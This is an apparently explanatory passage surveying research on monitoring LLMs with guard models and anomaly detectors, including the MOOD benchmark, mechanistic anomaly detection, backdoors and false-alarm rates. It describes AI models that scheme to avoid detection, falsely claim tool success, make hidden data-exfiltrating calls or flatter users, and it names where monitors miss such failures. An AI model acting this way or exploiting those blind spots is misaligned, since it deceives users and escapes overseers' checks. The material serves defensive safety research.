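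Attacks in odd encodings are the easiest for an anomaly detector to catch, because a request in an unfamiliar cipher has the same improbable character patterns as the gibberish that perplexity filters caught. This advantage depends on what the operator's users normally send. Customers of a bakery's chatbot rarely send encoded text, but programmers often paste long strings of encoded data into a coding assistant.

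Hostile language probably stands out too, at least against a baseline of polite instructions. The low miss rates on OffensEval and Davidson support this, although those posts may stand out partly because of where they came from. On a service where ordinary users swear at each other, abuse would be part of the baseline.

Plainly worded harmful requests need not stand out. The poor results on HarmBench, BeaverTails and XSTest are good evidence of this, since the detector missed most of the requests even though it could use differences of source. AdvBench seems to be an exception, because its instructions are plain and the detector caught most of them. They may share a recognisable phrasing, since the classifiers that Wang, Wei and colleagues trained still flagged AdvBench prompts after the harmful content was removed. An attacker who does not write in that style gives the detector fewer cues.

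Attacks split into innocent parts are even harder to detect. If each part has the same distribution as normal requests, D is zero for any single part. A detector that examines the parts one at a time then catches attacks only as often as it flags harmless requests, or 1 in 100 at a 1 per cent false positive rate. A detector has to examine the whole sequence to do better.

A prompt and its response can likewise each look normal when the pair is harmful. Akrout and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks where a missing package is and receives an unauthorised refund of $250. The question and the refund confirmation are both routine on their own. Suppose half of a shop's customers ask about deliveries and half request refunds they are owed, and the assistant normally gives each group the right kind of reply. If a fault swaps the replies, the questions and the replies each keep their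 usual distribution, so D is 0 for either one alone. But D is 1 for the pairs, because none of the new pairs occurs in normal use.

A detector can use that difference only if its score depends on how the question and reply fit together. Akrout and colleagues present their method as a way to catch such cases, but it predicts prompts and responses with separate models and then adds their squared errors. If the safe models predict both the question and the reply better than the unsafe ones do, their total error is also smaller, so with the threshold at zero the method would label the refund safe.

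## Whether anomaly detectors catch failures that nobody listed

Operators can train a guard model on every kind of failure they know about. An anomaly detector is therefore worth adding mainly if it catches kinds they don't know about, which is hard to test. Public guard models have learned from huge collections of unsafe conversations, so to test a detector, a researcher would first have to discover several new kinds of failure. Once the results were public, developers would add those failures to the next guard's training data, and the test would soon be out of date.

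*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by withholding known failures. The researchers train their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of conversations, then test them on seven kinds of failure that the set leaves out. They call the benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

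### How the benchmark works

The guard models learn from 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from hh-rlhf, one of the collections that Ganguly and colleagues used. A language model wrote the responses, with instructions on how much harmful intent to show. Another model then scored how harmful each response really was, and the researchers used the scores to sort the conversations into safe and unsafe.

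| Withheld failure | What the model does | Test conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request disguised by, for example, a simple cipher | 583 |
| Missing tools | Claims that a tool call worked when the tool failed or didn't exist | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Makes a call nobody asked for, such as emailing out the user's data, and doesn't mention it | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes a program with a security flaw | 1,998 |
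| Scheming | Reasons about a hidden harmful goal and how to avoid detection | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user heavily and endorses whatever they say | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into self-damaging behaviour | 1,499 |

For the last three kinds, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts and only the responses are new, so a detector can't score well on them just by recognising where the prompts came from. Many of the tests in *Trust The Typical* were weaker because a detector could do that.

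The withheld failures are not completely new to the guards, because the original training text of their underlying language models probably included discussion of jailbreaks and flattery. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a guard learns which behaviour counts as harmful mostly from its later training. They also used a language model to search the guard's training conversations for the withheld failures. It flagged under 1 per cent of the conversations for most kinds of failure, but 2.9 per cent for jailbreaks and 7.8 per cent for controlling responses. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the model that did the search. Even so, controlling responses are probably the least novel of the seven, since the training set was full of responses written with harmful intent.

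The researchers run each detector on 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind and set its threshold so that it flags 1 per cent of them, or about 22. They then measure recall on each unsafe test set.

### Adding an anomaly score to a guard's score

Feng and colleagues test two main anomaly scores. One is the perplexity of the conversation according to a model trained on the safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's own activations from those that safe conversations produce. They combine an anomaly score with the guard's score by a weighted sum,

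combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold for the combined score is 9. A conversation with a guard score of 3 and a distance of 50 gets a combined score of 8 and passes. Another with the same guard score but a distance of 80 gets 11 and raises an alarm because it is less familiar.

A large λ gives unfamiliarity more influence but can outweigh what the guard has learned. The researchers choose the largest λ that doesn't lower recall on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation. They never use the withheld failures to choose it, because an operator could not tune a detector on failures nobody had discovered.

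The table gives recall for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. The guard in the last column has no anomaly score and was also trained on the other six withheld kinds.

| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both | Guard trained on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
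| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding both anomaly scores raises average recall from 38.8 to 45.7 per cent. Those averages include the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, and the guard alone already catches 90.8 per cent of those. For the seven withheld kinds alone, the average rises from 31.3 to 39.2 per cent, a slightly larger gain. The combined detector still misses about three in five of the failures it was built to catch.

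This is good evidence for using both approaches together. The guard misses more than half of the jailbreaks, and the anomaly scores catch a large share of those without any examples of jailbreaks and without raising the false positive rate on familiar traffic. Adding both scores also improved the average for all six guard models that the researchers built, by 5 to 8 percentage points for five of them but by only 0.4 points for the largest Gemma model.

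The benefit depends on the threshold. If the operator accepts a false positive rate of 2 per cent instead of 1, the guard alone reaches 44.1 per cent on the researchers' own average, almost as high as the combination at 1 per cent. For this model, adding the anomaly scores therefore helps about as much as doubling the permitted false alarms. At a stricter rate of 0.5 per cent, adding both scores gains only 1.8 points, but this estimate is rough because the threshold is based on about 11 safe conversations.

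The researchers also tried to measure unfamiliarity by training five guards and taking the highest of their scores. They expected the scores to differ on unfamiliar conversations, but the scores were mostly similar, even when they were wrong, and average recall fell slightly.

### Failures that both methods miss

None of these combinations catches 10 per cent of the deception about tool calls or the insecure code. Flagging conversations at random would catch 1 per cent at this threshold, and the guard alone catches less than 1 per cent of the conversations with missing tools or insecure code. It evidently gives many of them safer scores than ordinary harmless conversations.

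Feng and colleagues suggest how this can happen. Tool calls in the training data always succeed and are labeled "safe". In one test conversation, a user asks for a playlist, the tool returns an error, and the model tells the user that the playlist is ready. The guard has probably learned to treat tool calls as a sign of safety, so it does not flag the false claim.

An anomaly detector should flag the error message, but perplexity is an average, so a detector that relies on it can miss a short anomaly in a long conversation. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of about 14 per cent, the perplexity is 7.4. If 10 of them instead have a probability of about 1 in 22,000, it rises only to 8.7. Perplexity easily varies by more than that among harmless conversations.

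By contrast, an extremely sycophantic response contains surprising words throughout, which raises the average. This fits the results, in which perplexity adds 8.7 percentage points for sycophancy and nothing for either kind of tool-call deception.

Averaging also weakens the Mahalanobis score. When the researchers averaged the guard's activations over all tokens before measuring the distance, recall for hidden tool calls was 1.3 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent when they used only the last token's activations. Taking the largest value at any token lowered recall further, to 0.1 per cent, so averaging is only part of the problem. The last token probably works best because the guard is trained to give its verdict there and the activations at that point summarise the whole conversation.

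A guard keeps the distinctions that its training rewards but can discard others, including whatever makes a new failure unusual. An anomaly detector that reads the guard's activations would then miss that failure. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of one of their larger guards and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses fell along the same line, and the Mahalanobis score added relatively little for them.

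### Larger guards and more varied training

An operator could use a better guard instead of adding anomaly scores, which only sometimes make up for a guard's smaller size. Feng and colleagues report that a small guard with anomaly scores outperforms one about 20 times larger without them. This is true of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, averages 36.7 per cent with both anomaly scores, while the 32-billion version averages 36.0 per cent alone. But in the Gemma family, the 2-billion version with both scores averages 34.8 per cent, well below the 27-billion version's 40.4 per cent.

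More varied training data is a stronger alternative. The researchers tested it by training a guard on the original data plus six of the seven withheld failures, then measuring recall on the seventh. They repeated this with each failure left out in turn, and the last column of the table shows the results.

They conclude that variety helps with some failures but not reliably. They compare the guard trained on all six extra kinds with six separate guards, each trained on one extra kind, and count a failure as caught by the separate guards if any of the six flags it. If a guard learns something general from variety itself, the single guard should do better than the six put together. It does for scheming (81.6 against 58.4 per cent) and for hidden tool calls (40.7 against 23.5 per cent). Its results for the other five kinds of failure are similar or slightly worse.

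This comparison puts the single guard at a disadvantage. Each of the six separate guards has a 1 per cent false positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6 per cent of harmless conversations. The single guard has to match them while flagging only 1 per cent.

Varied training does better than anomaly scores on the withheld failures, averaging 51.8 per cent against 39.2 per cent for the original guard with both anomaly scores. Its average is higher in all six models. Part of this lead comes from the similarity between the two kinds of tool-call deception, since training a guard on one helps it catch the other. Without those two kinds, the averages for Gemma 2 9B are 58.3 per cent with varied training and 54.3 per cent with anomaly scores. The remaining lead comes almost entirely from scheming, while anomaly scores do better on jailbreaks.

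Training on labelled examples of known failures helps a guard catch unknown ones more than critics of threat detection tend to assume, at least when the unknown failures have something in common with the known ones. Anomaly scores help most when a new failure has an unusual form, as encoded jailbreaks do. A guard could use both varied training and anomaly scores, but the experiment on varied training tested only guards without anomaly scores, and the scores may help less as the guard's training broadens. Both methods miss almost all insecure code, with recall under 2 per cent in every column.

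### The Swahili test

The 1 per cent false positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. To test unfamiliar but harmless ones, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the thresholds unchanged.

| Detector (Gemma 2 9B) | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
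| Guard with both | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili samples | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis score raises so many false alarms in Swahili that the guard is almost unusable for Swahili speakers. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that define normal, false alarms fell to 7.6 per cent and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8 per cent. They argue that developers can easily remove false alarms this way after checking that the conversations are harmless.

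Twenty examples among tens of thousands can have such an effect because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of the baseline, and a few very distant points increase that spread a great deal. Suppose 50,000 English conversations have a variance of 1 along some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 1,000 units away in that direction. Their Mahalanobis distance is then 1,000. Adding 20 of them to the baseline raises the variance to about 1 + (20/50,000) × 1,000² = 401, so the standard deviation becomes about 20 and the distance falls to about 50.

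By the same arithmetic, the repair also moves a harmful Swahili conversation closer to normal. Translating a request into a language where safety training is weak is a known jailbreak technique, so the repair may let through attacks that the anomaly score would have caught. All 500 Swahili conversations in the test were safe, so it can't show whether this happens or how well the guard itself recognises harm in Swahili. A guard that flagged nothing in Swahili would also get a perfect score of zero false alarms.

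The repair also requires someone to notice the problem and collect the samples. Each new language, subject or file format could need its own batch, and the detector keeps flagging the affected people's conversations until that batch arrives.

A milder measure of unfamiliarity avoids most of this problem. The researchers prompted an ordinary instruction-following model to estimate how certain it was about whether a conversation was safe, and used its uncertainty as the anomaly score. Combined with the guard, this score flagged only 1.1 per cent of the Swahili conversations. Average recall rose from 38.8 to 41.2 per cent, about a third of the gain from using perplexity and Mahalanobis distance together.

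### The right output for the wrong reason

All of these detectors look for unusual conversations, so they may miss a fault in the model itself that produces ordinary-looking ones, such as a conversation in which the model reaches a correct-looking answer in an abnormal way. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, proposed a detector that tests whether an output arose for the usual internal reasons.

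Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault with cameras pointed at it. An AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. In all the training examples, the picture shows a diamond because a diamond is there. The model then predicts that some plan will also end with a diamond on camera. The diamond might be safe, or a thief might swap it for a fake between two frames. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so inspecting it doesn't help. But if the plan involves the theft, the model has to represent the theft somewhere to predict its result, and the usual explanation for the picture, that a stable object keeps reflecting light in the same way, no longer applies.

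Ordinary anomaly detection flags inputs that are unusual in themselves, while mechanistic anomaly detection flags inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. They can flag different inputs, because a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary input abnormally. Christiano hoped that a mechanistic detector could catch a model that behaves well in training just to avoid correction, then betrays its operators after deployment. The model's honest and deceptive answers would have different internal causes, even if both looked reasonable from outside.

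The method faces two difficulties. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, and finding one was a large part of ARC's research programme. The method might also be too sensitive, repeating the Swahili problem inside the model. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the training examples, it is always safe for that reason. When the AI later stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag a fake.

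ARC sketches a possible solution for this case. If the diamond also sits on a pressure plate, a real diamond explains both the picture and the plate's reading, whether it is safe through luck or through a good defence. A thief has to fake the two separately. A detector could therefore look for a common cause of the two signals and ignore how the diamond came to be safe. The proposal remained a sketch because it depends on how "explanation" is defined, and that definition is still missing.

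### Experiments on models with a planted quirk

Researchers can test a simpler version of the idea without that definition. They record a model's activations on trusted examples, then treat activations that differ statistically from those as a sign of an abnormal process. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) did this at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

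Researchers trained two small language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names associated with a character called Alice. They trained the models to follow a flawed rule of thumb when the prompt contained one of 16 names associated with Bob. They then trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, and tested them on hard questions with 12 other names of each type. A good detector would give the Bob-type prompts higher anomaly scores.

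The table shows the AUROC averaged over many detectors, where 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 (quirk not learned) |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 (quirk not learned) |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 (quirk not learned) |
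| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection was excellent for arithmetic and unreliable for everything else. Problems with the experiment could explain several of the poor results. Llama didn't learn the flawed rule for three of the tasks, so there was nothing abnormal to detect. The answer was "true" for almost all the easy science questions and "false" for almost all the hard ones, a shift that could make any detector less accurate, and the population questions had a similar problem. Neither explanation applies to Llama's sentiment results, because the model learned to behave differently for Bob. The best detector reached 0.74 on that task, but the average one did little better than guessing.

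The good results may also depend partly on the names in the prompts. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, and detectors could succeed by recognising it. Adding more names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one. Even with the extra names, detectors scored well on a modular arithmetic task for which Mistral had hardly learned the flawed rule. They also separated the two characters about equally well whether or not the flawed rule gave the correct answer. This second result is desirable, because a detector of faulty reasoning should flag a right answer reached by a bad rule. But both results would also occur if the detectors were responding to the type of name.

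Johnston and colleagues also tried more elaborate measurements. One estimates how much the answer would change if they altered each part of the model, which comes closer to Christiano's idea of asking what caused an output. These measurements did well in a few cases where plain activations failed, but they were worse overall, and simply combining the two didn't help. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had similarly found that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

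Most of the detectors that used activations succeeded and failed in the same cases. The best predictor of success was the distance between the average activations for the two characters, relative to the overall spread. More sophisticated detectors therefore gained little, because a better formula for distance can't make up for activations that barely differ between the two kinds of prompt. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that a model can behave abnormally in ways that matter without these methods reliably detecting it. The group gave the work lower priority.

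*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that measures changes in a model's confidence instead of its activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and records how each change affects the model's confidence in its own output. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanism, a change that disrupts the model's output on one should also disrupt its output on the other. The detector therefore compares each new input with a small trusted set and flags it if the confidence changes are only weakly correlated.

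Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoored models and report an AUROC above 0.98 for every kind of language-model backdoor they tried. Some of the models had been trained to disguise the backdoor's effect on activations, which defeats methods such as Mahalanobis distance. This is a much better result than EleutherAI's, but on a different and probably easier problem. Keenan and colleagues argue that because a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, it must depend on weights that ordinary outputs hardly use. Changing those weights then affects how the model handles the triggered input but not the trusted ones. A fault that uses the same weights as normal work, such as the coding agent's deletion of the only copy of a folder, would probably not stand out in this way. The evidence for anomalies other than backdoors is still preliminary.

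### Backdoors that cannot feasibly be found

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any method that inspects the model before an attack. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain cases in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a client who hires a contractor to train a classifier and wants to check the result.

One way to build a backdoor works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The contractor adds a check to the model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives whatever output the contractor has chosen, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. The client can test the model on as many inputs as time allows and will practically never hit a valid signature by accident. Suppose only one string of 128 bits would activate the backdoor. A client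 trying a billion billion strings per second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all.

This hides the backdoor only from a client who is limited to submitting inputs and seeing outputs. Someone who could read the model's weights and code might find the added check. Another construction hides the backdoor even from a client who has the complete model and its training data. The contractor follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. However, this proof covers particular algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, and language models aren't trained that way.

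Both proofs also assume that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems, such as forging a signature without the key, in a practical amount of time. Most modern cryptography depends on such assumptions, and few experts doubt them. If these assumptions hold, a better anomaly detector won't help a client who examines the model in advance, because the model behaves normally on every input the client can find.

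Unlike the client, a guard that runs while the model is in use can examine the attacker's input when it arrives and monitor the model's response. ARC expected this to be far easier than finding a backdoor in a model that isn't running. The proofs don't rule out detection at this stage, and the results of Keenan and colleagues suggest that it often works. But the first alarm comes during the attack, so it is useful only if the guard can block the output in time.

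How much control the attacker had over training also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. The training process has to learn the trigger from these examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same process and learn it too. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and was impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

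This result does not contradict the earlier proofs, because the attackers in those proofs write to the weights or choose the random numbers directly. It means that an undetectable attack requires deep access to training. Kaneko's defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. An operator who has never seen the trigger has no such examples, so the result favours threat detection after an attack has been discovered but offers little protection against the first attack.

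### Faults already in the baseline

A backdoor is inactive during normal use, so an anomaly detector might detect it when it activates. The detector cannot detect a fault that is always present, because it learns the fault as part of normal behavior.

Suppose a chatbot flatters everyone, and its operator can rate flattery on a numerical scale where plain answers average 2 and flattering ones average 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the detector's baseline consists of plain answers, a typical flattering reply is six standard deviations from the mean and raises an alarm. If the baseline comes from the chatbot's own conversations, the same reply is at the mean, and the detector instead flags a plain, honest answer, which is now six standard deviations away.

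A fault that affects only part of the baseline causes similar trouble. Let c be the share of baseline conversations that contain the fault, and suppose the operator sets the threshold so that a share α of the baseline raises an alarm. Even if every one of those alarms falls on a faulty conversation, the detector flags at most α/c of them. If the fault looks the same in future conversations,

recall ≤ α/c.

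If 10 per cent of baseline conversations contain flattery and the operator sets the threshold for a false positive rate of 1 per cent on that baseline, the detector catches at most a tenth of flattering replies. If every baseline conversation contains flattery, it catches 1 per cent, the same as flagging at random. This limit follows from how the operator sets the threshold, so changing the distance formula, embedding or internal measurement does not affect it. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms lowers the limit further.

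MOOD's results for sycophancy therefore depend on how the researchers chose the training data. The combined detector catches 59.9 per cent of the extremely sycophantic responses because those data contain almost none, with matches in 0.3 per cent of the guard's training conversations. A company that builds its baseline from its own chatbot's traffic may catch fewer, because that traffic may already include sycophantic responses. Feng and colleagues note that people have found sycophancy in deployed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that training on users' feedback can encourage it.

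Mechanistic anomaly detection has the same limitation. ARC assumes that in the training set the diamond is really there whenever it appears on camera, or at least that the share of bad cases is below some small number ε. The detector then flags an output if it could be due to reasons that account for no more than ε of the training cases. A larger ε tolerates more bad cases in the training set, but it also makes the detector flag more outputs that have rare, harmless reasons. If the fault is behind nearly every training case, no usable value of ε lets the detector flag it.

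An operator can reduce the problem by having people review the baseline, or by building it from a source unlikely to share the fault, such as an earlier model. But reviewers will remove only the faults they recognise, and they could also describe those faults. A guard trained on correctly labelled examples of flattering and plain answers can flag flattery however common it is, because its score depends on how the two differ rather than on which is rarer.

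## Whether the false alarms can be borne

On most services, harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, so a detector that flags even a small share of the harmless ones can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### Precision when harm is rare

Let π be the base rate, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. Among N conversations, Nπ are harmful, so the detector raises Nπr true alarms. The other N(1 − π) are harmless and produce N(1 − π)f false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, which is a case of Bayes' rule:

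precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A detector with a recall of 95 per cent catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones. If its false positive rate is 1 per cent, it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. The table shows the results for other false positive rates at the same recall.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
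|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90.5% |

Half the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires a false positive rate of f = πr/(1 − π), or about 1 in 10,500 here. Better recall hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 100 harmful conversations at a false positive rate of 1 per cent would still have a precision of only 1 per cent.

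These rates apply to whole conversations. If a guard checks every message separately and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, about 18 per cent of harmless 20-message conversations will trigger at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Even with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66 per cent of alarms would be real. With 70 per cent recall, that falls to 58 per cent. If the site tolerated 100 false alarms a day, about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

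Axelsson wanted at least half the alarms to be real because studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. He knew of no such experiments in computer security, so this standard is rough.

He then compared published detectors with his target, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The anomaly detectors' rates were at least ten times too high, while the best signature detector came close. But all the results he classed as anomaly detection came from one earlier study, and two learned detectors tested on system calls, the kind of data that Forrest and colleagues used, also came close. So the comparison is better evidence that the target is hard to meet than that anomaly detectors can never meet it.

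Many tests of language-model monitors are too small to show whether a detector meets a target like this. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) calls a false positive rate of 1.04 per cent "remarkably low", but this represents two false alarms in 193 error-free chains of reasoning. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 3.7 per cent. A common rule of thumb is that if no errors occur in n cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. By this rule, showing that a false positive rate is below 1 in 10,500 takes about 31,500 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

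Measuring what a guard misses is also difficult. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) applies the same rule to missed suicide and self-harm risk, using a random sample of 600 real conversations that clinicians reviewed. With a sample of that size, the rule can show only that a rate is below 0.5 per cent. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, the sample would have only a 6 per cent chance of containing even one.

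### Scoring a few features at a time

Most published tests of anomaly detectors use false positive rates of 1 to 5 per cent. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison with a supervised detector. Its detectors, built for six language models, use the activations at the last token of each model's own response.

Activations are hard to model because each one is a list of thousands of numbers. Chen and colleagues first convert them with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that turns each list into a longer one that is mostly zeros. For some of the models, it expands about 4,000 numbers into about 16,000, called features, of which only about 100 are active for a typical response. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

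Similar responses tend to activate many of the same features, so the researchers group the safe responses into 50 to 200 clusters and treat each cluster as its own kind of normal. This avoids using a single average that falls between, say, cooking and programming. On LLaMA3 8B, 22 dimensions explain 90 per cent of the variation among the most active features of a typical cluster, compared with 72 for all the safe data and features together.

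Their simpler method, FreqMask-KM, keeps the 25 to 400 features that are active most often in safe responses and ignores the rest. It finds the cluster centre μ closest to a new response and adds up the differences on the features it has kept:

score = Σⱼ |zⱼ − μⱼ|.

For example, if the method keeps three features, a nearest centre of (4, 0, 1) and a new response of (3, 2, 1) give a score of 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. A more elaborate method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster. It tries to reconstruct the original activations from those features and treats a large error as an anomaly.

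The detectors learned from about 165,000 safe examples. For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe on labelled safe and unsafe examples. The table shows recall at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, averaged over harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. For each model, the last column gives the recall of the best of the seven anomaly detectors they tested, which include older methods.

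| Model | Supervised probe | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Best anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 96.4% | 67.5% | 68.5% | 69.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 90.5% | 45.7% | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 42.9% | 58.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 94.8% | 53.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 26.4% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 87.6% | 28.7% | 35.9% | 35.9% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the gap in AUROC is only 0.04 to 0.08 on the five larger models. The gap looks much wider at a fixed false positive rate, where even the best anomaly detector for each model misses five to nine times as many harmful examples as the probe.

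The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because it was trained on the same kinds of harm that appear in the test. Its lead would probably shrink, and might disappear, on a kind of harm missing from its training. For known harms, though, the lead is strong evidence that labelled examples are worth having.

The anomaly detectors also had some help from harmful examples, because the researchers chose each detector's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe data. The settings greatly affected performance. On Ministral, using 100 clusters instead of 50 lowered FreqMask-KM's AUROC from 0.914 to 0.768. On Qwen3 with 100 clusters, keeping 50 features gave an AUROC of 0.378, worse than guessing, while keeping 200 gave 0.915.

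A false positive rate of 5 per cent is also far too high for an alarm that goes straight to a person. In the example of a million conversations, Gemma's best anomaly detector would raise about 64 true alarms and the supervised probe 94, each alongside about 50,000 false ones. Both detectors would need a much stricter threshold, and the published results do not show how either performs at one.

### New kinds of harmless use

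Chen and colleagues also tested the detector on two harmless datasets that differed from the text used to define normal. One was HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The other was a set of ordinary requests for help from hh-rlhf. The researchers kept the threshold that flagged 5 per cent of familiar safe examples.

| Model | New harmless examples flagged | After calibration | AUROC | After calibration |
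|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.2% | 0.265 | 0.986 |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 1.2% | 0.522 | 0.973 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 15.5% | 1.5% | 0.712 | 0.978 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.3% | 0.386 | 0.985 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 4.1% | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 2.6% | 0.454 | 0.962 |

Before calibration, FreqMask-KM flagged most of the new harmless examples on four of the six models. On three models its AUROC was below 0.5, which means a harmless example usually looked more anomalous than a harmful one. This agrees with the Swahili test by Feng and colleagues, but the new material was ordinary text that any assistant might receive.

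Calibration adjusts the detector's score separately in each cluster. It replaces the score s with a·s + b, fitting a and b for each cluster to labelled examples. In clusters with few labelled examples, a and b stay close to the values that fit all the data. This works because harmful and harmless unfamiliar text gather in different clusters. Half the harmful examples fell into two to nine clusters, depending on the model, and half the new harmless ones fell into one to three others.

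The repair depends on threat data. Chen and colleagues calibrated the detector with about 3,100 unsafe examples and about 540 new harmless ones, 1 per cent of each set. Once the detector has learned which clusters contain known harms, it is partly a threat detector. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, an operator would have to search about 31 million to collect 3,100 harmful ones from ordinary traffic. The operator would probably take them from public collections or from deliberate attacks on its own system instead.

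Far fewer examples may be enough to partly fix the problem. With roughly ten harmful examples, FreqMask-KM reached an AUROC of between 0.73 and 0.89. With the full 1 per cent, LearnedMask-LoRA scored higher than the supervised probe in the same comparison on all six models. This is good evidence that a model of normal behaviour makes a small number of labels more useful, but not that it helps with unlisted harms, because the calibration sample came from the same harmful collections as the test. A new attack could fall into a cluster that calibration has marked as harmless.

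Chen and colleagues do not recommend replacing supervised detectors with their own. They warn that an operator troubled by false alarms may loosen the threshold and so miss more real harm.

### Keeping the baseline current

New kinds of harmless use appear in real services all the time. Tax questions surge before a filing deadline, a new feature lets users upload spreadsheets, or the company starts selling in another country. Suppose a detector flags 1 per cent of familiar traffic and half of the conversations about a new feature. If the feature accounts for 5 per cent of traffic, the overall false positive rate rises to 3.45 per cent. A service with a million conversations a day then gets about 34,500 false alarms instead of 10,000.

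Some methods are meant to guarantee that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested several on mathematical reasoning, and those designed to limit false alarms mostly did so, although one exceeded its targets of 5 and 10 per cent on one model. But these methods set the threshold from past examples, so the guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes.

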